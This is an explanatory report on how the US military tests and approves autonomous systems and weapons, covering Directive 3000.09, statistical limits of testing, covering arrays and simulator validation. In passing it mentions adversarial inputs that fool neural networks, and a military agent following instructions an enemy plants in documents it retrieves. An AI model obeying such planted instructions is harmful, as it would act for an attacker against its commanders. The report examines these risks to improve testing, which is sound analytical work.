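# Testing military autonomous systems: where practice falls short and how failures can improve it

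## What is a military autonomous system supposed to pass before it is used?

A military autonomous system is a machine that, once started, chooses its own actions for some task without continuous human control. Some of these machines are weapons. Others scout, carry supplies or hunt for mines. Before an armed force gives one to its units, it has to find out whether the machine does what it should and whether it suits the job. Specialists group all of that work under the name test, evaluation, verification and validation, or TEVV. The fullest public record of how it is meant to go is American, and the central text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials cite by its number, Directive 3000.09. (The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.)

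### Four kinds of checking

Testing means collecting data on how a system performs. Engineers testing a small drone that finds and follows vehicles on the ground might fly it over forty vehicles and record which ones it picks out. Evaluation means judging those results, perhaps deciding that 34 out of 40 is good enough for scouting but not for anything more dangerous. Verification means checking the drone against its written specification. If the specification requires it to keep a lorry in view for ten minutes at 60 kilometres an hour, the engineers time it. Validation means checking that the drone serves its purpose in the conditions where soldiers will use it.

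A drone can pass verification and still fail validation. It may track every lorry for the required ten minutes over a dry, open test range, then lose most of them in forested terrain because whoever wrote the specification did not consider tree cover.

### Which drones count as autonomous weapons

That drone is an autonomous system but not a weapon. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to unarmed platforms, but the ordinary rules for buying and testing equipment do. Once the army fits a warhead, the classification depends on who picks the target. The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may do nearly everything else itself, including searching,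 tracking and choosing when to fire. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the categories depend mainly on the operator's role rather than on how advanced the technology is.

A "specific group" can be one particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. An operator who sends the drone against the six lorries now crossing a bridge has therefore selected the targets. If the operator instead sends it against any lorry of that model in the valley, the drone selects the targets.

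A weapon's class and intended use determine whether it needs a review by senior officials in addition to the usual tests and legal checks.

| Version of the drone | Class under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed; follows vehicles and sends back video | Outside the directive | No |
| Armed; attacks the vehicle or convoy that an operator has selected | Semi-autonomous weapon system | No |
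| Armed; attacks any vehicle of a given type that it finds in an area | Autonomous weapon system | Yes, twice |
| Armed; under an operator's supervision, intercepts a mass drone attack on a staffed base or crewed ship | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | No |
| Armed; under an operator's supervision, defends deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels against enemy equipment | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | No |
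| Carries a jammer and disables vehicles' radios without physical force | Autonomous weapon system, non-lethal and non-kinetic | No |

Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends partly on its owner's intention. It is semi-autonomous if the owner intends it to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A drone whose software could choose targets itself may therefore enter service without senior review, as long as nobody plans to use it that way. According to Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the US armed forces already field some such weapons. Commanders need specific approval to switch such a drone to autonomous attack later. But testers who based their tests on the intended use may have gathered little evidence about how the drone performs in that mode.

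*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should also cover software that commands weapons, because a program that selects targets and directs a munition can lead to a death even though it is not itself a munition.

### From requirement to fielding

Suppose the army wants the version of the drone that attacks any vehicle of a given type in an area, which has to pass every step. The army first writes down what the drone must do, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, assesses the requirement. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the drafting of "concrete, testable requirements" for every part that is not AI. For the AI, which in this drone is the software that identifies target vehicles, the chief digital and AI officer issues testing guidance. That officer also works with the under secretary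 to develop testable requirements for applying the department's ethical principles for AI.

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs must each approve the drone before formal development begins. For a smaller programme, this means after the preliminary design review. The drone isn't finished at this stage, so the officials check its design and the plans. The design must leave the people who command and operate the drone "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when and how it uses force. The drone must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. The army must have test plans whose rigour matches the harm that a mistaken attack could do, and lawyers must have completed a preliminary review.

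The company that builds the drone tests it first, in simulation, on the bench and on a range, largely to show that it meets the contract. The army's programme office, which manages the purchase, can refuse a drone that does not. Government engineers join in during developmental testing, which overlaps with the company's tests, to look for faults while they are still cheap to fix and to check the drone against each item in the specification. The research under secretary oversees the standards for these tests and evaluates the tests to judge the risk of failure. After a bad result, the drone normally goes back to the company, and the official who decides on the programme's next stage can hold it there.

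In operational testing, ordinary soldiers rather than engineers fly the drone on a realistic mission while others play the enemy. The test is run by an army agency outside the programme office. Above that agency, the Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office) evaluates the weapons under its oversight. It must also approve operational test plans, but only for major defence programmes and others on its oversight list. A cheap drone may be neither, in which case nobody outside the army has to approve its plan. The office can withhold approval of a plan and report poor results to the defense secretary and Congress, but it cannot forbid the army to field the drone. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff in 2025.

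Military lawyers review whether the drone is consistent with domestic and international law, above all the law of war, as their counterparts in some other countries do. The department's General Counsel coordinates the review for any weapon that goes to the senior officials. The services may support only weapons that are consistent with the law, so an adverse opinion should rule the drone out. The lawyers depend on the testers because they cannot learn from a specification whether the drone distinguishes an army lorry from a farmer's.

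Then the drone goes up for approval again, and the list of signatories changes. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, while the policy under secretary and the Vice Chairman remain. This time they must confirm, among other things, that:

- operators and commanders have demonstrably been able to exercise judgement over the drone's use, with the training and controls they will really have;
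- tests have assessed the drone under realistic conditions, including enemy action;
- tests have shown that engineers can reprogram the drone fast enough to correct unintended behaviour that appears later;
- somebody is monitoring for changes in the surroundings, the data and the use that could cause failures;
- the lawyers have finished.

Neither of the officials who oversee testing signs at this point. The research under secretary signed earlier, before most of the evidence existed. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has a representative on the working group that advises the signatories, but no vote. The three signatories may well listen closely to that representative, but under these rules they could approve a drone over the testers' objections.

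In the last step, fielding, the army makes the drone available for operational use. Sending a prototype to a war counts as fielding, but taking it to an exercise does not. The army must certify that it has trained the operators, and regional commanders must use the drone in ways consistent with its design, testing and approval. In practice, that should keep the drone within its tested envelope, the range of conditions for which test evidence exists.

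### What the tests have to show

The directive's one short section on testing requires weapons to work as anticipated "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The drone must therefore work against enemy crews who throw nets over their lorries, park among civilian traffic, set out decoys or jam the radio link, and who change tactics when one stops working. The Department of Defense definition of failure covers failures caused by all of these tactics, as well as by spoofing, coding errors, operators' mistakes and situations that nobody foresaw. If a decoy causes the drone to hit a bus, the system has failed, even if every component worked to specification.

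The tests are chiefly meant to guard against unintended engagements, which are uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. These include collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Testers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", which appears only when the parts of a system act together, and repeatedly test the weapon's resistance to cyberattack.

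The directive gives no figure for how rare a mistaken attack must be. It requires "sufficient confidence", and it defines minimising failure as reducing the risk to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job. The under secretary for research oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability and on new methods of verification and testing, which suggests that in January 2023 the department did not consider its existing methods sufficient.

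The phrase about human judgement is harder still to test. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive never makes clear what an "appropriate level" is or who will determine it. The government argues, in a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that the flexibility is deliberate because the right level differs between weapons, missions and even functions of one weapon. A fixed rule would suit neither a missile-defence gun nor a hunting drone. But testers can't verify that the level is appropriate unless somebody turns "appropriate" into a measurable requirement for this particular drone.

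Testing continues after the first operational test. As the operational test office directs, the army must keep collecting data and test later changes to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features. If an update gives the drone a new operating state, such as waiting on the ground for vehicles to pass, that state needs its own tests. Changes in how the drone moves between states, such as from following to attacking, may require a new operational test of the whole system. The army must also watch for changes in the operating environment that require more testing, even if the code has not changed.

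### Exemptions, waivers and what outsiders can see

Every armed version of the drone in the table, including those exempt from senior review, still needs verification, validation, developmental and operational tests, and a legal review. Officials are supposed to document the reason for the exemption before formal development and again before fielding.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four senior officials who take part in the two reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. As worded, the waiver covers only that review, so the duty to test remains. The defence law for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify the congressional defence committees of each waiver within 30 days, in an unclassified document that describes the weapon and gives the waiver's reason and expected duration. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The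 NDAA* that no further notice is due when a waiver outlasts the expected period, so one could run for years without fresh scrutiny.

Little is public about how this works in practice. Lawfare, citing the Congressional Research Service, reported that as of 2019 no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. The department has since become much more eager to buy autonomous weapons, but DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described it as disclosing little about which weapons the process has covered. Congress receives an annual report on approvals and deployments, required through 2029, but outsiders cannot tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon.

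### Faster routes to the same place

The sequence above is the full-length one, but since 2020 the Pentagon has sorted its purchases into several acquisition pathways, some of them much quicker. The urgent pathway is meant to put equipment in soldiers' hands within two years. The middle tier allows up to five years, either to build a prototype that units can use or to field technology that already works. The software pathway is meant to produce a first usable release within a year and frequent updates afterwards. The choice of pathway affects which tests the law requires. Federal law has long barred major programmes from going beyond a small first production run until initial operational testing is complete. But Congress left middle-tier programmes out of the legal definition of a major programme, and a cheap drone would rarely reach the cost threshold anyway. Directive 3000.09 fills part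 of the gap, because its testing requirements apply whatever the pathway and whether or not the operational test office has the weapon on its list, but it does not provide an outside body to check the quality of the tests.

The Pentagon is also changing who is in charge. In mid-2026 Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). He has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives October 2027 as the target for its initial operations and the end of December 2026 as the deadline for conferring with Congress about its powers to buy equipment. Officials already face explicit pressure to approve the use of weapons that shoot down drones. A Hegseth memo of November 2026 instructs them to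 record any delay or denial of a request to use these weapons as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). An official who delays a request to run one more test would therefore have to record that risk.

### A directive under revision

The 2023 directive replaced one from 2012. Breaking Defense found that the rewrite added a flowchart and the advisory working group but no major new limits. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2023 directive was still the latest version in March 2026. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, a review every year after that, and standardised TEVV methods for national security AI within 120 days.

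A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth asking how the department would reduce the risks of any revision that "compresses" TEVV. He warned of friendly fire and civilian deaths, and said adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to provoke such incidents. According to Tan, the update was still pending in late July. The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the department has issued the update, so some of the provisions described here may no longer be in force. Congress may also step in. According to a July 2026 comparison by Basumallik and colleagues, the House draft of the next defence law would give the department a year to update its policy, while the Senate draft would write much of the policy into law.

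Whatever the new text contains, an approved drone will come with signatures and with evidence from tests of one version of its software, in certain places and against certain opponents. Because the evidence is limited to those conditions, approval proves less than it seems to. A separate question is what happens when someone, perhaps the soldier flying the drone, learns that the approval was wrong.

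## Why is autonomy harder to test than an ordinary weapon?

Before buying a new artillery shell, an army needs to test it in only some combinations of wind, temperature and barrel elevation, because engineers understand the physics of flight. If they know where the shell lands at 10°C and at 20°C, they can calculate where it lands at 15°C. The gun's crew watch for problems that the calculations don't cover, such as fog, refugees on the road or a wrong map reference, and hold fire when they notice one. Autonomous weapons are harder to test because engineers often have no equivalent of ballistics for predicting how the software will pick targets. The software also has to notice the problems a crew would, so testers must find out how reliably it does.

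Engineers can test some autonomous systems in the usual way. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a paper for the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses, gives the example of anti-lock brakes, which compare an easily understood sensor reading with a threshold. Testing gets harder as a machine takes more things into account.

### More situations than anyone can try

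Take the drone that attacks any vehicle of a given type that it finds in an area. Suppose ten factors affect whether it picks the right vehicle: light, weather, season, ground cover, viewing angle, distance, speed, camouflage, civilian traffic and jamming. If each factor had only four settings, such as noon, dusk, moonlight and darkness for light, there would be 4^10, or 1,048,576, combinations. At twenty test flights a day, trying each one once would take more than 143 years.

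Five more factors of the same kind raise the total to about 1.07 billion, and another five to about 1.1 trillion. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives a similar range, estimating that an autonomous system could easily face "billions to trillions" of combinations of conditions. The order of events matters too, because a drone that has just lost sight of a lorry behind a barn may treat the next lorry differently. Sparrow and colleagues call this growth in the possible combinations of inputs, memory contents, missions and actions "state-space explosion".

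When there are too many possible cases to test, test designers normally choose a small set of informative runs and infer the results of the rest, or they take a sample and apply statistics. Both shortcuts depend on assumptions that autonomy undermines.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the army wants 95% confidence that the drone attacks the wrong vehicle in fewer than 1 run in 1,000. Call the probability of failure on one run p. If the runs are independent, the chance of n runs in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The testers need enough clean runs that a drone with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would have only a 5% chance of completing them:

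(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) = −2.9957 ÷ −0.0010005 ≈ 2,994.2

They therefore need 2,995 runs without a failure. If one run fails, they need about 4,740, because they must also allow for the chance that a bad drone gets through with one mistake. For catastrophic failures of systems that contain explosives, Sparrow and colleagues cite typical limits of 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. Proving the first by trial would take about three million runs without a failure. Engineers instead use analysis to show that a system meets such limits, which requires them to know how it can fail.

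The calculation assumes that each run is an independent draw from the conditions of real use, and that p stays the same. Three hundred flights over one range on one sunny afternoon share the same sun, ground and lorries. If a low sun blinds the camera, those flights are closer to one trial of low sun than to three hundred. Testers also do not know how often each condition will occur in a war. Sparrow and colleagues conclude that statistical sampling will not solve the problem because the relevant distributions are likely to be unknown, even without an enemy.

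An enemy makes testing harder still, because it can make a rare failure common. Suppose a drone errs only when it encounters one pattern of camouflage net, which makes it attack the wrong vehicle one time in five. If one test run in 400 includes that net, the overall failure rate is 1 in 2,000, which is half the limit. If the enemy then works out what happened and hangs the same net over every lorry, the failure rate rises to 1 in 5, or 200 times the limit, although neither the drone nor its software has changed.

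The adversary "always gets a vote", as Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, put it in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, and it can use subtler methods than nets. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) describes an attack that creates the illusion of nearby objects, so that an uncrewed aircraft keeps swerving to avoid collisions. A pilot might look out of the window, see nothing there and carry on. Small, carefully chosen changes to an input can also deceive software that has learned from examples.

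In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, also from the Institute for Defense Analyses, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) recommended that testers measure how quickly an opponent can find a new trick and how quickly their own side can counter it. A commander would learn more from this than from a pass against last year's tricks, but the results would partly reflect the organisation that maintains the drone.

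### Why testers cannot fill in the gaps

The drone recognises lorries with a neural network, a program that engineers train on labelled pictures instead of writing rules. Training adjusts a very large number of internal values until the network's answers match the labels. Engineers can read those values, but they usually cannot turn them into a rule such as "six wheels and a canvas roof". Testers can use theory to predict how a shell will behave between two test points, but they have no such theory for the network. The Department of Defense's developmental test office warns that small changes in the input often produce chaotic changes in the output. The drone may therefore recognise a lorry at noon and at dusk but fail to recognise it at four in the afternoon.

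A network can also score well for the wrong reason. Haugh and colleagues mention image-analysis systems that learned to tell American from Russian equipment by how brightly lit the pictures were. They give no source for this story, but it could happen if most of the American vehicles in the training set were photographed in sunshine. Brightness would then predict the label, and a test on pictures from the same collection would not expose the mistake. Better data would help, but armies hide their equipment and tactics, so realistic pictures of a future enemy are scarce.

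*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025), by British engineers at the company Synoptix, separates several questions that a single accuracy score combines. Does the system give the same answer when it receives the same input twice? Does a small change in the input cause a large change in the answer? Does performance fall gradually or collapse near the edge of the conditions the system was designed for? A drone could recognise 98% of lorries and still do badly on all of these. The paper also describes validating the boundary of those conditions as an open research question.

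If testers could see how the software reaches its answers, they could predict more of its behaviour in untested scenarios. Porter and colleagues therefore put transparency ahead of performance testing. They also found that, in several systems, companies' proprietary claims had kept testers from inspecting software that they could otherwise have inspected.

### Requirements that do not define a good decision

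Testers can check a decision only if they know what a good one would be. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a robot arm that must pick up a tool without hitting anything else. Engineers who are not specialists in autonomy may write "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool", which contradict each other because a tool is an object. They may then list the objects to avoid, which permits the arm to hit anything missing from the list. Or they may drop the behaviour from the requirements as untestable, so the designer has to guess what the arm should do.

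A requirement to attack a certain type of lorry has the same weakness. Suppose such a lorry stops beside a school bus. Breaking off the attack is clearly right if the lorry carries blankets, but the decision is harder to judge if it carries rockets that are about to hit friendly troops. Traditional requirements omit much of this because a human crew would reason from the commander's purpose. For the drone, someone has to write it down before testers can score the result.

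Some choices about which errors to accept have no correct answer. Sparrow and colleagues describe a Doppler radar, which finds vehicles by their motion. It should detect fast vehicles almost perfectly, so if it misses them, engineers can look for a fault to repair. With slow vehicles, wind causes false alarms, and raising the detection threshold reduces them but makes the radar miss more real targets. Testers can measure the misses and false alarms, but a commander has to decide which mixture is acceptable. A parked vehicle may look identical to its background, in which case no setting helps. For many autonomous systems, nobody has a theory that predicts which problems will be easy, like the fast vehicle, and which will be impossible, like the parked one.

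### Other machines and the people in charge

Autonomous systems have to be preprogrammed to coordinate with each other, even when different companies build them, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) points out. Human pilots who meet unexpectedly can talk to each other and draw on shared training and intuition. Suppose two companies' drones both avoid collisions by descending. Each passes its own tests, but when they meet, both descend and collide. Ten types of machine form 45 possible pairs and 120 possible trios, and no single manufacturer has a reason to test them all. Porter and colleagues recommended centralising responsibility for such tests and holding regular joint exercises.

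Human operators make it harder to find the cause of a failure. If a radar operator keeps missing one type of threat, the radar may be failing to detect it, or the software may be misclassifying it, rating it as not needing an alert, or giving an ineffective alert. The operator may also be overlooking a good alert. These faults all produce the same missed threat on the score sheet, but each needs a different repair. To tell them apart, testers need records of what happened inside the software as well as what the operator saw and did.

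Operators also adapt to the machine. If its advice keeps changing or takes too long to understand, Larwood and colleagues expect some operators to start ignoring it and others to accept it without understanding it. Both habits develop over weeks of use, so a short test with newly trained operators will probably miss them.

### Software that changes after the test

At twenty flights a day, the 2,995 clean runs take 150 days. If the company updates the software weekly, it will have replaced it twenty-one times before the last flight. The Department of Defense guidebook envisages weekly or even daily updates for some systems. Schmidt and Guertin (2025), in *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, report that the Navy has shown it can update combat software during a deployment. With conventional code, engineers can often argue that a change to the map display does not affect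 targeting. Retraining a neural network may change its output for any input, so the old runs are weak evidence about the new version until testers repeat at least some of them.

A few systems may keep learning in the field, though this is not yet widespread, according to the guidebook. In the guidebook's example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which could make it useless on bare earth. Tests of such a system provide only a "snapshot" of its behavior, which may later change. The system may also lose skills it seldom uses, including ones that matter greatly in a rare emergency.

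A system's mission can change even if its software stays the same. The Americans built the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb to hit fixed targets such as buildings, and crews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. An autonomous aircraft designed to navigate by GPS in a small war cannot rely on a crew to improvise when a stronger enemy jams the signal, so testers have to establish in advance whether it can operate without GPS.

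### What general-purpose models and agents add

The lorry-recognising drone has one narrow job, but armed forces also want to use general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which learn from very broad data to perform many tasks. A model trained this way has more ways to fail than one trained for a single military job. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that high scores on general benchmarks do not establish fitness for a particular military task. Aviation authorities, similarly, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general. The paper is a polemic against AI companies' influence over safety standards, but this point holds regardless, because a tester who doesn't know what a model is for cannot decide which situations to try.

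An AI agent combines such a model with memory, software tools and a control loop to pursue a goal over many steps. In June 2026 the Department of Defense launched Agent Network, which is meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present options to commanders. It is a command tool rather than a weapon, but its mistakes could still affect whom a unit attacks. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented test practices, identifies eight assumptions behind them, and concludes that agents weaken all eight.

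Autonomy is harder to test partly because repeated trials can give different results. A planning agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete fifty steps without an error only about 60% of the time, if the steps were independent. In practice, an early error changes what the agent does next, so the errors are not independent and this calculation doesn't hold. The agent may also give two headquarters staffs different plans for the same problem, even though neither staff has made a mistake. Testers then have to measure how much the plans vary as well as how good each one is.

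The agent also chooses some of its own inputs. For example, an agent that tracks the ships around a naval task group might query whichever sensors it predicts will be useful. If testers add fog, the agent may consult different sensors, and the testers cannot easily tell whether the fog or the change of sensors caused a bad result. The documents an agent retrieves can also be dangerous, because a model may follow instructions that an enemy has planted in them.

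An agent's memory makes its test results go out of date even when its software has not been updated. The naval agent passes its picture of the situation from one watch to the next, including its own earlier guesses, and the new officer cannot tell the guesses from sightings. Weeks later, the agent may behave differently than it did when it passed the test, although its version number is the same and no rule calls for a retest. Its priorities can also shift, and an order to move a unit looks the same whether the agent is correctly responding to new intelligence or has misread the commander's intent.

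Groups of agents are even harder to test. Three agents may each produce a sound plan, one for supply, one for strikes and one for reconnaissance, but base them on different timetables. Engineers can test a conventional interface against a fixed specification, but these agents communicate in text they write as they go. Richard and colleagues cite research in which the reported effects of seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. They tested no military agents themselves and inferred much of their argument from how agents work. They also relied on public documents, mainly American, British and NATO ones, so they may have missed solutions developed in classified programmes.

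### A list from 2018 that is still current

Specialists anticipated most of these difficulties. In 2018 Haugh and colleagues published ten recurring challenges drawn from Pentagon training materials then in preparation. All ten reappear in some form in recent literature. The right-hand column is based on the 2025 guidebook except where it names another source.

| Challenge listed in 2018 | Why it remained open in 2025–26 |
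|---|---|
| Measuring what happens inside the machine's reasoning | Developers cannot interpret the internal mechanisms of the most advanced models, according to Richard and colleagues |
| Linking results to particular behaviours | Testers often lack the internal data to find root causes |
| Comparing the machine's internal picture with reality | Testers find that picture hard to observe and measure |
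| Designing tactics and training along with the machine | Planners have no history of autonomous battles to learn from |
| Human trust | Measures for human-machine teams are incomplete and immature |
| Safety where a single error can be very costly | Experts surveyed at a 2022 workshop ranked safety as the most critical challenge |
| Weaknesses that an enemy can exploit | Few proven test techniques exist |
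| Emergent behaviour | The number of tests grows exponentially with each added agent, according to Richard and colleagues |
| Changes after fielding | Existing practice has no method for retesting a system that changes while its version stays the same, according to Richard and colleagues |
| Checking the training data | Common data standards are lacking, and companies may withhold data |

The guidebook lists partial remedies for every open challenge, including simulation and runtime assurance, in which a simple monitor overrides the autonomy before it breaks a safety limit. But it does not show that any combination of these remedies is sufficient.

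### Nobody can test a soldier exhaustively either

Armies give recruits rifles without first testing them in a million situations. They certify people task by task, supervise them, and allow them more freedom as they show competence. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends a similar "task-based certification" for machines. Porter and colleagues proposed treating the most difficult systems like medical residents. The army would first field the least risky function under supervision, while the machine recorded what it would have done with the riskier ones. Human operators are an imperfect standard too. According to the guidebook, accidents with the department's systems kill several people every year, even with highly trained operators.

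This objection shows that demanding exhaustive testing is unreasonable, but not that a short exam reveals as much about a drone as about a person. A driving examiner learns a good deal in forty minutes because she already knows how people see and think. A learner who brakes for a child in sunshine will also recognise a child in a raincoat. Learners fail mostly because of tiredness, haste or fear, which instructors know how to look for. Khlaaf and West describe AI failures as "distinctly and unpredictably different" from human ones, and therefore reject human performance as a measure of acceptable risk.

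Autonomous weapons also differ from ordinary ones in how copies fail. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same time. If a thousand drones each make one attack a day, and each fails independently once in 1,000 attacks, the commander can expect about one mistaken attack a day. If they instead fail only in a condition that arises on one day in a thousand, the long-run rate is the same, but all thousand attack the wrong target on that day.

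The contrast with people is real, but soldiers share mistakes too, since a whole battalion can follow the same bad map or doctrine. Identical systems also have advantages. A trial of one drone is evidence about every drone with the same hardware and software, whereas one soldier's exam is little evidence about the next soldier. Engineers who find a fault can also correct it across the fleet.

Khlaaf and West are right that matching the average human does not make a weapon safe enough. But a commander who must send either a drone or a crew still needs to know which makes fewer mistakes, and a fair trial of both can help answer that. The results apply only to conditions like those in the trial. In other conditions, the commander has long experience of how crews fail but much less of how the drone does.

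## What can today's test methods show, and where do they stop?

A team testing the lorry-hunting drone can choose from many methods, and each one finds some kinds of failure and misses others. The Department of Defense guidebook of September 2025, written chiefly for the government's developmental testers, is the main statement of current American practice. It describes twenty-nine methods and marks which of fifteen challenges each one helps with.

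### What the guidebook recommends and what binds testers

The Department of Defense guidebook advises testers to alternate between methods that cover many situations cheaply and methods that cover a few situations accurately. A team might simulate 10,000 flights, repeat a few dozen of them with a real drone, and correct the simulator wherever the results differ. The team then combines the results in an assurance case, a structured argument that links claims about the drone to the evidence for them. One claim might be that the drone breaks off whenever it loses sight of its target. The team lists the flights, simulations and proofs that support this claim, along with any known reasons to doubt it, which specialists call defeaters.

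The guidebook describes itself as "not a directive", so it makes none of this compulsory. Some of the duties it mentions are binding, but only because other documents impose them. Department regulations require statistical test design, Instruction 5000.61 requires officials to verify, validate and accredit any simulation that supports a decision, and Directive 3000.09 sets the testing duties for weapons. Testers otherwise choose their own methods, and the guidebook says that many methods will not suit every programme. Its chapters on test design, simulation and runtime assurance do not set a minimum number of runs, a required match between simulator and flight, or an acceptable failure rate.

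Some flexibility makes sense, since a supply robot does not need the same evidence as an armed drone. But two teams could both follow the guidebook and finish with very different amounts of evidence. The guidance is also incomplete, as the 2025 edition still leaves the tools for some methods, including substitute aircraft and human performance standards, to future updates. The testing office held its first workshop on autonomy in 2015, and the Department of War's *Autonomous Systems* page gave 2024 as the guidebook's planned publication date.

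### Choosing which flights to make

Ten factors with four settings each can be combined in 1,048,576 ways. Instead of flying every combination, testers can use a covering array, a list of runs in which every combination of settings for any two factors appears at least once. Stronger arrays do the same for three or more factors at a time.

Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of settings, so the array must cover 45 × 16 = 720 combinations. One flight covers 45 of them because it fixes a setting for all ten factors. Mathematicians have built an array of 26 runs that covers every such combination for up to fifteen factors with four settings each. The drone's testers can drop five of the array's columns and use the other ten. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that the smallest possible size of such arrays is generally unknown, so a smaller one may exist. At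 twenty flights a day, 26 flights take less than two days.

Testing pairs of factors is a sensible place to start because one or two factors trigger most software failures, and progressively fewer failures need three or more. NIST calls this the interaction rule. In its example, a program fails only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2, which a test of every pair could reveal. In one NASA database program, 67% of the failures needed only one setting, and 93% needed no more than two. NIST's *Our Research Program* traces the work to a 2001 paper on medical devices, whose failures involved one to four variables. The failures in thousands of later reports, from many kinds of software, almost never involved more than six.

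A set of flights that covers every pair can still miss a failure that needs three factors. Suppose the drone attacks the wrong vehicle only when it looks steeply down at a camouflage net at dusk. The 26 flights might include these three:

| Flight | Light | Camouflage | Viewing angle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Dusk | Net | Shallow | Correct |
| 11 | Dusk | None | Steep | Correct |
| 19 | Noon | Net | Steep | Correct |
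| Not flown | Dusk | Net | Steep | Attacks the wrong vehicle |

The testers have flown at dusk with a net, at dusk with a steep angle, and with a net and a steep angle, but never with all three together. Any 26 flights would miss at least 38 of the 64 combinations of three four-level factors, because each flight covers only one. If the testers assign the real settings to the array at random, they have at least a 59% chance of missing any particular three-way combination. Covering every three-way combination takes at least 64 flights. Covering every combination of six factors takes at least 4^6 = 4,096, or about 205 days of flying.

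After 26 clean flights, the testers can say that no pair of the listed settings makes the drone fail every time, but they cannot rule out a failure that happens only sometimes. If dusk and a net together cause a mistake one time in five, and the array includes that pair once, that flight will probably go well. The flights also don't show the effect of factors the testers left off the list, such as mud on a lorry's roof.

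The interaction rule may also be less reliable for a neural network, whose output may depend on thousands of pixels at once. "Dusk" is one setting in the array, but it covers a great many different images. Richard and colleagues point out that nobody has validated the rule for AI agents.

A covering array is designed to find failures, so testers who want to estimate how common failures are need a different sample, one that resembles real use. Suppose the drone's network recognises 95% of target lorries and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for targets. In a test set with equal numbers of each, 99% of the vehicles it identifies as targets are real targets. On a road with 200 civilian vehicles for every target, it picks an average of 2 civilian vehicles for every 0.95 targets, so only 32% of its picks are right. A report that gave only the first figure would badly mislead a commander.

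The Department of Defense guidebook also recommends sequential testing, in which the results of each batch of flights determine the next. If the drone hesitates twice at dusk, the team flies more dusk missions. This finds weaknesses sooner, but the flights are no longer a fair sample of ordinary use, so the analysts have to correct for that.

### Simulation, and how its errors reach the verdict

A simulator for the drone needs a model of the world, a model of the aircraft and its sensors, and the drone's decision software. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends running the exact software that will fly, where practical, and using government-owned simulators so that the developer does not control the test. If a half-hour flight takes ten seconds to simulate, one computer can run 10,000 flights in about 28 hours. Some autonomy software behaves realistically only at normal speed, and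 the same computer would then need about 208 days.

Testers must validate the simulator before relying on it. They first state what they will use it for, because officials accredit simulators only for specific uses. They then choose conditions for real flights, concentrating on the factors that most affect the simulator's results, and fly the same missions in the simulator and with the real aircraft. Finally, they compare the results, look for patterns in the differences, correct the models and repeat the comparison.

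The guidebook tells testers to compare the spread of results as well as the average. For example, suppose the simulator predicts that the drone will pick the right vehicle on 95% of flights, both at noon and at dusk, but it actually succeeds 99% of the time at noon and 91% at dusk. With equal numbers of flights at each time, the real average is also 95%, so comparing only the averages would not reveal that the simulator overestimates the drone's performance at dusk.

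Running more simulations does not correct this error. After 10,000 simulated dusk flights, the statistical margin of error is less than half a percentage point, but the estimate is still four points too high. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, the testers would need about 280 real flights at dusk, which is two weeks of flying for a single light condition. They cannot fly that many for every condition, so they validate the simulator in some conditions and assume it is also accurate in similar ones.

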